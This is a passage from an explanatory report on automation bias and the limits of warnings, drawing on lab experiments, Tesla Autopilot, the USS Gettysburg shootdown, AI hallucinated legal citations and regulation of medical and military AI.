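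### Practice with real failures

Practice gave the students in Berlin the most protection, but only against the kind of failure they had practised. Those who had experienced missed alarms kept a closer watch when the aid reported nothing wrong, calling up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only been warned. When the aid raised an alarm at the end of the test but named the wrong fault, about three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the practised group did no better than the warned group.

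Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust a specific part of a machine rather than the whole machine. If so, training need not destroy trust in the whole system, but it has to cover each important failure separately. A Patriot crew that had practised with missiles the system failed to track, as at Dhahran, might be no better at questioning the system when it labeled an aircraft as a missile.

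*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined how long the effect lasts. In a newer version of the spacecraft simulation, 88 students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. The experimenters warned them all to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before it made the mistake the researchers were studying.

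Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure. Since only 11 students made the error, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. The difference did not shrink over the two hours. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking. They also did not take significantly longer to reach a decision, although a common objection to encouraging operators to question a machine is that it will slow them down.

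Checking the readings did not always stop students from following the wrong advice. Five of the 11 who followed it had called up every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers asked afterwards what the readings had shown, four of the five seemed not to have taken them in, much like the drivers who crashed into an obstacle they were watching.

These experiments measured *c*, the share of the machine's mistakes that operators catch, which the Army had never measured for Patriot. For wrong diagnoses, *c* was about 0.26 in the 2008 experiment. In the 2010 experiment it was 0.80 for students who had received only a warning and about 0.95 for those who had also seen a failure. The participants in both experiments were engineering students using much the same simulation, so a modest change in preparation or procedure can apparently make a large difference. Since *c* varied this much in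 one laboratory, nobody can safely guess its value for a missile battery.

Raising *c* from 0.80 to 0.95 would stop three-quarters of the mistakes that now get past the operator, with no improvement to the machine.

### Doctors and AI advice

Doctors have years of training in the task, which might help them notice when a machine is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

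| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more often than a right one when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would hardly be acceptable, so these figures do not predict how often patients would be harmed. They do show how strongly a suggestion can influence an expert. The first ten cases, in which every suggestion was correct, were the opposite of failure training. They resemble the way many people first see a new system, in a demonstration where everything works.

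Ignoring the AI would be a poor solution. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (the figure probably refers to odds), while wrong advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were without help. The review also notes that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. Warnings are therefore likely to work best when doctors can quickly check the answer independently, and worst when they can't, which is also what makes the AI most useful to them.

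More recent experiments have tested warnings directly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which participants classified images of patients' tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The researchers invented the disease, the images and the AI so that prior knowledge could not affect the results. One experiment tested whether people interpret the same facts about an AI differently when the wording emphasises how often it is wrong. Similarly, a missile crew could be told that its system is 98 percent accurate or that half of the same system's "missile" labels are false.

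This result is more hopeful for warnings than the Berlin one, but the two are compatible. The tissue experiments tested how far people adopt an AI's bias, whereas the Berlin students had to notice a failure while busy with other work. The disease in the tissue experiments was also invented, so no participant had experience with it, and the results are weaker evidence about radiologists who can compare the AI's answer with years of experience.

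### How long the effects last

| Treatment | What it changed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | People took on less of an AI's bias, but most busy operators still missed the first failure | Had mostly failed by the first missed alarm in a 100-minute test |
| Stated error rate | Trust and reliance came closer to the right level | During the experiment |
| Reasons for errors | Less rejection of the aid after a mistake, but also some undeserved trust | During the experiment |
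| Conditions for errors | Trained drivers took over sooner when they could predict a failure, but 28% crashed in a study that included instructions on limits | Crashes came after about 30 minutes of driving |
| Practice with failures | Far fewer errors of the kind practised, and no clear benefit for other kinds | More checking for at least two hours |

Two hours is short compared with the months that may pass between a soldier's training and an attack. The Berlin researchers did not bring their students back after a few weeks, so their results don't show how often operators should repeat the practice. The students were also young, and their mistakes could damage only a simulated spacecraft. Fear might make a real crew check more carefully, or leave them no attention for checking. On the A330, a frightened copilot with recent simulator practice did not call for the procedure he had practised.

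The evidence still suggests that practice works better than a warning, where researchers have compared them directly, and that giving people a specific number works better than leaving them to guess. It is less clear whether an error rate works better than a description of the conditions in which automation fails, because no experiment here compared the two. The missile example suggests that crews would benefit from both, and the Berlin results suggest that they should then practise on the mistake they have read about. For Patriot, this would mean showing trainees many friendly aircraft falsely labelled as missiles, at roughly the rate they would meet in a war, and telling them afterwards which ones they shot down.

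### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, is a test of written warnings on a much larger scale. It can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Unlike pilots or missile crews, most drivers get no instructor and take no test on the system. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers may learn about a new function from the notes to a software update.

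In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The system had failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. The owner's manual said that the steering function was for highways without cross traffic, but the car allowed drivers to use it elsewhere. The NTSB found that this design contributed to the crash by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

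In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver also died. This time the NTSB faulted Tesla for not limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to this kind of system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

Tesla's argument is consistent with how the industry classifies these systems, since the human is legally driving throughout. It also lets drivers use the system on roads where it may work perfectly well. But it assumes that a driver who has read about a limit will act on it, and Tesla had evidence against this from its own president, Jon McNeill. Shortly before the 2016 crash, McNeill tried Autopilot and wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with emails and calls, and admitted in the same message that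 this was not a recommended use.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These counts show that drivers kept making an error that the manual had warned them about. Determining whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall would require a comparison with similar journeys without it.

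In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update, accepting that the controls on the steering function "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched the function on, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. On the safety engineers' ranking, Tesla was moving from written instructions to warnings and engineered safeguards. It added no training, and Kahn and colleagues found that drivers could easily skip the written summary and ignore some of the new safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

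Courts have also had to divide responsibility between a company that gave a warning and a driver who did not follow it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

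## USS Gettysburg, 2024–2026: a watch team unaware of a faulty identification system

Unlike Tesla's drivers, who were given a written warning, the sailors on watch aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg had no warning that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. They believed it was working in the early hours of 22 December 2024, when the ship fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

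The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. It blacked out the names, punishments and many of the conclusions, so the fullest public accounts come from journalists who questioned Navy officials that day and quoted the remaining text.

### How the ship tells friend from enemy

The Gettysburg carries Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Sailors run it from the ship's combat information center. The radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but the crew needs other equipment to find out whose it is.

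The Gettysburg used Mode 5 for IFF. Its predecessor, Mode 4, had performed poorly in Iraq in 2003. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* (2014) describes a final query, sent just before firing, that a friendly aircraft should answer even if its Mode 5 transponder is on standby.

Link 16 is a radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange data about what they detect. Friendly aircraft also use it to report their own position and identity. A third system, Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), shares the underlying measurements. It combines radar and IFF readings from several ships and aircraft into a single track, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*.

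A jet with a broken IFF set can therefore still identify itself over Link 16, and a ship with a broken one can use readings from nearby units. This protection is weakest when several systems have trouble at once, as they did around the Gettysburg. The table combines faults reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, by Seck, and in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

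| Equipment | Trouble before the shootdown |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent failures, including out-of-date returns on the display, missing Mode 5 returns and tracks that spiralled |
| IFF together with CEC | IFF returns did not match up with CEC data |
| Link 16 | Noticeably worse for weeks, with many losses in the last days and hours |
| Aircraft's own position reports over Link 16 | Deficient on the Gettysburg, in a way the public accounts do not explain |
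| E-2D Hawkeye, the radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |

### The night of the shootdown

The strike group had just carried out its first attack on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two of each, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, so the crew had good reason to expect more.

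The watch team had a poor idea of where their own aircraft were. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had not taken part in planning the attack, and the air wing's defence briefing did not reach every unit. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, by Seck's account, and came back more than two hours before the ship fired. Commanders then switched some of the strike jets to defending the group. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to object. Some radio calls went unacknowledged as the jets came back, and observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored the coverage only shortly before firing.

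Two of the returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship's crew took them for cruise missiles. The ship fired at both between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC. The first jet's crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected. The second jet's crew lit the afterburners and waited a moment longer, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet. The ship also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

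At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### What the watch did not know

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the combat information center changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Several watchstanders told investigators that the equipment failed frequently, but this knowledge did not reach the operators who took over.

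When a fault is intermittent, the display may look normal by the time the new watch arrives, and the outgoing sailors may not think to mention that it was wrong two hours earlier. The public accounts do not establish whether this happened on the Gettysburg.

According to TWZ, nobody properly reported the failures up the chain of command either. But Seck writes that the strike group left them essentially unaddressed, which suggests that someone there had heard of at least some of them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk, including the condition of its equipment. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

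A simple calculation shows why the watch needed to know. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a ship with working IFF gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and that a faulty set picks up only half of those replies, or 49. A cruise missile never replies. The crew can then work out how much more likely silence is from a missile than from a friendly aircraft:

Working IFF: 1 / 0.02 = 50 times as likely

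Faulty IFF: 1 / 0.51 ≈ 2 times as likely

A missing identification reply is strong evidence of a threat only if the equipment works. When the equipment is faulty, a missing reply is almost worthless as evidence, but it looks the same on the screen. Nobody had told the sailors on the Gettysburg that their equipment was faulty, so they treated weak evidence as strong.

A warning would have given the watch a reason to look for other evidence or ask the carrier, though it would not have identified the jets. According to The Washington Times, the report mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft to be friendly. The warning would also have carried a risk, because a crew that doubts its IFF may take longer to fire at a real cruise missile.

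### The ship's faults and the fleet's software

At the briefing, a Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", so at least part of the trouble was a design weakness in the software. Public accounts describe the Link 16 losses, however, only as current faults on this ship.

The cause of the IFF failures is harder to determine. A bad cable or a worn part could explain an intermittent fault on one ship, but IFF returns that do not match CEC data sound very much like the problem the officer described. If that was the cause, what looked like a fault in the ship's own equipment was a design weakness, and other Aegis crews needed the same warning. The Navy has not publicly said which symptoms came from the software.

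It is also unclear when the Navy learned of the weakness. The officer said "we discovered" it when discussing the Gettysburg incident, which suggests that the Navy learned of it after the shootdown. But the officer also mentioned several Aegis software problems that the Navy had identified, and gave no dates for them. More than 30 warships were involved in the region's fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the shootdown, so another ship could have noticed the IFF problem first, though no public account mentions one that did.

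### What the Pentagon's testers had found

Navy testers had used the Gettysburg for an operational test of Aegis in August and September 2023. The crew tracked crewed aircraft and simulated engagements against them, the kind of exercise that might expose an identification problem. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal year 2023, which covers this test and others on destroyers, raises concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and the ship's radar.

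DOT&E had reported reliability concerns about both the year before, and it repeated them in the 2024 edition of its *Aegis Modernization Program*, which covers the year to the end of September 2024, less than three months before the shootdown. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 edition names a fault in IFF. The IFF failures appeared on sailors' screens as wrong or missing returns, so the display problems could conceivably be related, but DOT&E does not describe the display problems in enough detail to tell. It kept some of its Aegis findings in classified reports.

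In July 2023 the Navy began an operational test of CEC together with the generation of Aegis that the Gettysburg carried. DOT&E judged the test inadequate in the 2023 edition of *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, because a shortage of one type of missile and unreliable E-2D aircraft had prevented several planned events. The Navy expected to complete the rest in fiscal year 2024, but it did no operational testing of CEC on Aegis ships that year and postponed completion until 2026.

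The Gettysburg therefore went into combat before anyone had adequately tested how these two systems worked together in realistic conditions. In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, testers took the cruiser USS Chosin to sea with the same version of Aegis they had tested on the Gettysburg. The 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that tracking exercises, including some with a destroyer on the same CEC network, revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. DOT&E does not say whether identification was one of them.

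DOT&E had also found problems with Mode 5 much earlier, during a large joint exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013. It saw deficiencies when Aegis and Patriot interrogated aircraft, and put the details in a classified report. Both systems needed to improve their use of the final query before firing. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16 because the services had not all adopted the same message standard. The Aegis ship could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 equipment were wrong. The Navy later sent out a correction to the operator manuals, so this finding did reach the sailors who needed it.

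DOT&E wanted another joint test of Aegis and Patriot. The exercise took place eleven years and several software versions before the shootdown, and no public evidence connects the 2013 deficiencies to the 2024 failures. But the exercise shows that the Pentagon knew IFF on Aegis ships could have trouble working with other systems.

According to the public record, sailors on the Gettysburg knew about the ship's own IFF faults before the shootdown, but the information did not reach the watch. There is no public proof that anyone had recognised the fleet-wide software weakness in time to issue a warning. The Navy may have failed to find that weakness rather than failed to pass it on, since it had not finished the test that seems most likely to have exposed it.

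### The captain's decision and the other levels

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. They wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, so some of the available information had evidently not reached him in a form he could use.

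Hawley accused the Army of hindsight bias for judging the Patriot tactical director of 2003 by data that someone could have called up. The same objection applies less strongly here, because the tactical director had only seconds, whereas the Navy's investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the incident. A captain is also responsible for the condition of the ship and the training of the crew, and the investigators held that this captain had been able to understand and reduce the problems with both. It is fair to expect a captain to ask whether the IFF is working before relying on it.

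The sailors who had just come on watch are harder to blame. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This criticism is reasonable for anyone who knew about the faults. Operators who had not heard of them were relying on the equipment as usual, although they could still have paid more attention to the other evidence.

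The investigators also thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so the admiral would have had to recognize the mistake and get an order through almost at once. There was more time to intervene earlier, while the jets were approaching and still labeled "unknown".

That would have required people who were used to working together, but the Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One strike group official complained that their joint practice at sea had lasted just two days, and that they went through a list of exercises with no chance to retry anything that did not work.

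In its own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16. Officials discussed the equipment with reporters, but anyone who read only the summary would think the causes were entirely human.

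Hodges left the ship in January 2025 after what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour, so the departure may not have been a punishment. An official said the Navy had taken action over "all the operators involved" but declined to say what action.

### Corrections and retraining

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Officials said the IFF software work was still under way. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, the strike group commander who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands.

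Unlike the Army after its 2006 Patriot test, the Navy announced work on the equipment and the training together. The totals measure effort, and officials gave no results. TWZ does not list the 15 initiatives, so it is unclear whether any requires an outgoing watch to tell the next one what is broken. Such a rule would take very little effort and could have helped on the Gettysburg even while the software remained faulty.

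The downed pilot's account reached social media months before the Navy published its report. Some of the aviators had doubted that anything would change. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody held accountable and nothing done to prevent a repeat.

### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

American aircraft came under friendly fire again in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in the first days of the war with Iran. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) mentions the losses but not which weapon the Kuwaitis used or why they mistook the jets for enemies.

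On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, US Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats against shipping and American forces, and that a full investigation was continuing. An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly.

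The Pentagon's chief spokesman announced the same day that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term does not identify a cause, since it would cover both a pilot who misread a correct display and one who trusted a wrong display. Without findings on either the F-15Es or the F-16, nobody outside the investigations can tell whether a known weakness contributed.

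## AI systems, 2023–2026: published limitations and the people who use them

The Navy has released little about which Aegis faults it knew of before the Gettysburg fired. Companies that develop large AI models are more open. With each major release, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and how it fails. System cards disclose that the model sometimes invents facts, and chatbots such as ChatGPT display a reminder to check their answers. This weakness is therefore public before most people start using the model.

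The published limitations of language models are harder to turn into training than those of Patriot or the 737 MAX. Patriot's clock error followed a simple rule. A battery that had run for about 20 hours without a restart could not track a Scud. A language model has no such limit and can answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. Its weakness is statistical, so the developer can publish an error rate, but that rate depends on what people ask.

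Boeing wrote the manual that airlines used to train pilots on the MAX, but an AI developer sells the same model to law firms, hospitals and armies. Each has to work out what the weakness means for its own staff, and do so again every few months when a new model arrives, while people using a chatbot at home have no employer to do this for them.

### System cards

In March 2023, OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-4 that the model could "hallucinate", meaning produce false statements that look like facts. OpenAI added that this could become more dangerous as models improved, because users who kept getting correct answers would stop checking. Psychologists had found 30 years earlier that people did the same with simulated aircraft.

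A newer model can also hallucinate more than an older one. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reported that the model hallucinated in about a third of cases on a test of questions about public figures, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. It also gave more correct answers, which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall. Someone who had learned from experience how far to trust o1 would have trusted o3 too much on this kind of question.

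Developers report error rates honestly in system cards, and the figures are useful to researchers, but a lawyer can't do much with them. An error rate for questions about famous people doesn't show how often the model will invent a court case. Recent cards can also run to well over a hundred pages, much of it about risks unrelated to the lawyer's job, such as cyberattacks. Somebody has to find the relevant weakness, test it on the firm's own kind of work and write an instruction, but a system card doesn't assign that task to anyone.

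### Invented legal citations

A legal citation has a regular form, with party names, a volume number, a page and a year. A language model produces text that resembles its training data, so it can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. It can also attach a false quotation to a real case.

The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who had done the research told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. OpenAI had published a warning about this weakness by then, but it had not reached him in a form he took in.

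In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued an opinion telling lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to check the results. Law firms also warned their lawyers. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Morgan & Morgan, a large US injury firm, had told its more than 1,000 lawyers that citing invented cases could get them fired, after a judge in Wyoming threatened to sanction two of them.

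People kept submitting AI-invented material to courts despite the warnings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025, with about 90 percent of them from that year. The database held 1,398 cases in early May 2026, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, found 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

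| Date of count | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 | |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

The average for 2025 was under two cases a day. The pace nearly tripled, then levelled off at about five a day. The levelling off might mean that lawyers and judges have begun to adapt, or only that one researcher can't add cases any faster. Some of the additions are probably older decisions that Charlotin found late.

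The totals count court decisions, so they leave out false citations that nobody noticed. They also include some doubtful cases, because Charlotin makes exceptions for certain decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Other lists have the same problem. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence includes a Nebraska case in which the lawyer denied using generative AI for the passage, and the court never established where the false citations came from.

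Counts of British court cases involving problems with AI use vary with the definition. In *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee counted confirmed and suspected cases up to early September. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

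### Who files them

The 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026 cover about two weeks. The AI user was a self-represented litigant in 28 of them and a lawyer in 18. In one of the other four, a court annulled a Québec arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. The database attributes the false citations in a Georgia murder appeal to both a prosecutor and a judge.

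Bar associations and law firms cannot instruct people who represent themselves. Most of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning from the court, which was probably the first instruction some of them had received on the subject. None had to pay a penalty. The database lists a sum between $1,000 and $17,200 for nine of the 18 lawyers.

Three of the lawyers had reportedly used legal research products from LexisNexis and CoCounsel. These products look up real documents and base their answers on them, which should make fabrications rarer. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading tools. The tools have changed since those tests, and a lawyer who pays for a specialist product has some excuse for expecting fewer errors.

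Some users may not realise that they are using AI at all, so they are unlikely to read the system card that describes its limitations. A senior English prosecutor cited a non-existent case in the High Court, and two judges later called the explanation for it "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

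### Checking every citation

Courts mostly respond by insisting that lawyers check their citations, which they should have been doing anyway. In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations. On 4 December 2026 it struck them and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It repeated that lawyers have to verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. One state's new court rule requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

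Boeing argued that MCAS could be left out of the manual because one procedure covers every cause. That argument works much better for legal citations than it did for pilots, because a lawyer can check every citation before every filing without having to notice anything unusual. A lawyer who opens each case and reads the cited page doesn't need to know about AI hallucinations.

A small calculation shows how much the check matters. Suppose that a brief contains 30 citations, that the AI invents a fraction *q* of them, and that the lawyer's check catches a fraction *c* of the inventions. The chance that at least one false citation reaches the court is then

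1 − (1 − *q* × (1 − *c*))³⁰

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Citations the AI invents | Share the lawyer catches | Briefs with a false citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 3% |

An AI that invents a tenth as many citations, but goes unchecked, puts twice as many bad briefs before the court as the old AI with a careful lawyer. The lawyer is also more likely to stop checking the better AI, because at one invented citation per 1,000, 97 of every 100 briefs have none and checking will seem wasted nearly every time.

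Checking that a cited case exists does not catch every error. In six of the 50 entries, the only errors listed were false quotations from cases or misrepresentations of them, which a search for the case name would not have revealed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted revising a brief with AI without verifying its citations. The corrected version no longer had quotation marks around the invented words, but it still misdescribed the cases.

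Citations invented by AI are close to a fair test of whether disclosing a weakness is enough by itself. The weakness is well known, lawyers have hours or days to check their citations rather than the seconds a missile crew gets, and a lawyer who ignores the problem may be fined or disciplined. Thousands of false citations have still reached judges. In June 2025, the English High Court ruled on two such cases and held that guidance alone was not enough to prevent the misuse of AI.

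Stricter rules are less certain to work. Long before ChatGPT existed, US federal courts required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing. Such a rule requires lawyers to check but does not build checking into their working day. Some courts have started to go further. A federal court in Maine struck out a brief in May 2026, and the outcome also included new procedures at the lawyer's firm. Hicks describes free tools that a firm or court could run on every filing to compare its citations with real court records.

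Nobody seems to have compared firms that run such a check with firms that only issue warnings. The database can't be used for this comparison because it doesn't show how many AI-assisted filings were sound. That number is probably large and growing. Hicks cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96 percent of law students working at firms used AI on the job, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

### Medical devices and clinical software

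Doctors are less able than lawyers to catch an AI's errors, because they can't check a scan reading the way a lawyer can look up a cited case. Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists, so doctors depend more on what the manufacturer tells them.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its general rules for prescription devices require the labelling to tell practitioners about any relevant hazards and precautions. These rules weren't written for AI and don't specify which error rates to include. In January 2025 the FDA published more specific draft guidance for AI devices, which recommended that manufacturers describe the model, the data used to develop it, its performance and its known limitations. The draft included an example of a short "model card". Such guidance isn't binding, and a draft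 carries even less weight.

Lin and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) examined the FDA's public summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not describe the study design, more than half omitted the training sample size, and about 95 percent gave no demographic information. Without that information, a hospital could not tell from the summary whether the device had been tested on patients like its own. The instructions supplied with the device may contain more detail, so the study measures public disclosure better than what clinicians receive.

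Software that only advises a doctor can be exempt from the medical device rules. Under a 2016 law, one condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA guidance from 2022 recommended that developers explain in plain language how the software works, how they validated it and where its limits are. Requiring that the doctor can review the basis is sensible, since people defer to an AI more when they can't check its answer, but the doctor also needs time to do the review, which the law can't provide.

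In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was wary of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, partly because of automation bias. It relaxed this position in January 2026, announcing that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. There is a case for the change, because adding bad options to a list doesn't make it more useful. But more software will present one answer without prior FDA review.

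A separate rule came closest to putting known weaknesses in front of clinicians. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users access to information about any predictive tool they supply, including its known risks and limitations and the settings where it should not be used. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to drop the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. Busy doctors were unlikely to read this information, but the staff who choose and configure a hospital's software could have used it to write local instructions.

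### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers Patriot's automatic mode.

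As written, the directive addresses most of Hawley's complaints. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also establish and periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions. If this text had applied in 2002, the Army could hardly have left out of its courses what it knew about Patriot, that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles.

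However, the requirement sets no deadline for revising a course after a test finding, and the directive contains nothing like the "get well" plan that the Army demands for faulty equipment. "Periodically" could mean every year or every ten years. The wording on testing and training also became weaker in 2023. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that these measures once had to "ensure" that a weapon functioned as expected, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

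The strictest part of the directive is a review by three senior officials before a weapon enters service. They must verify that adequate training on the weapon's limitations is available and that operators and commanders use it. They must also verify that the training, displays and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to measuring *c*, the share of the machine's errors that a crew catches.

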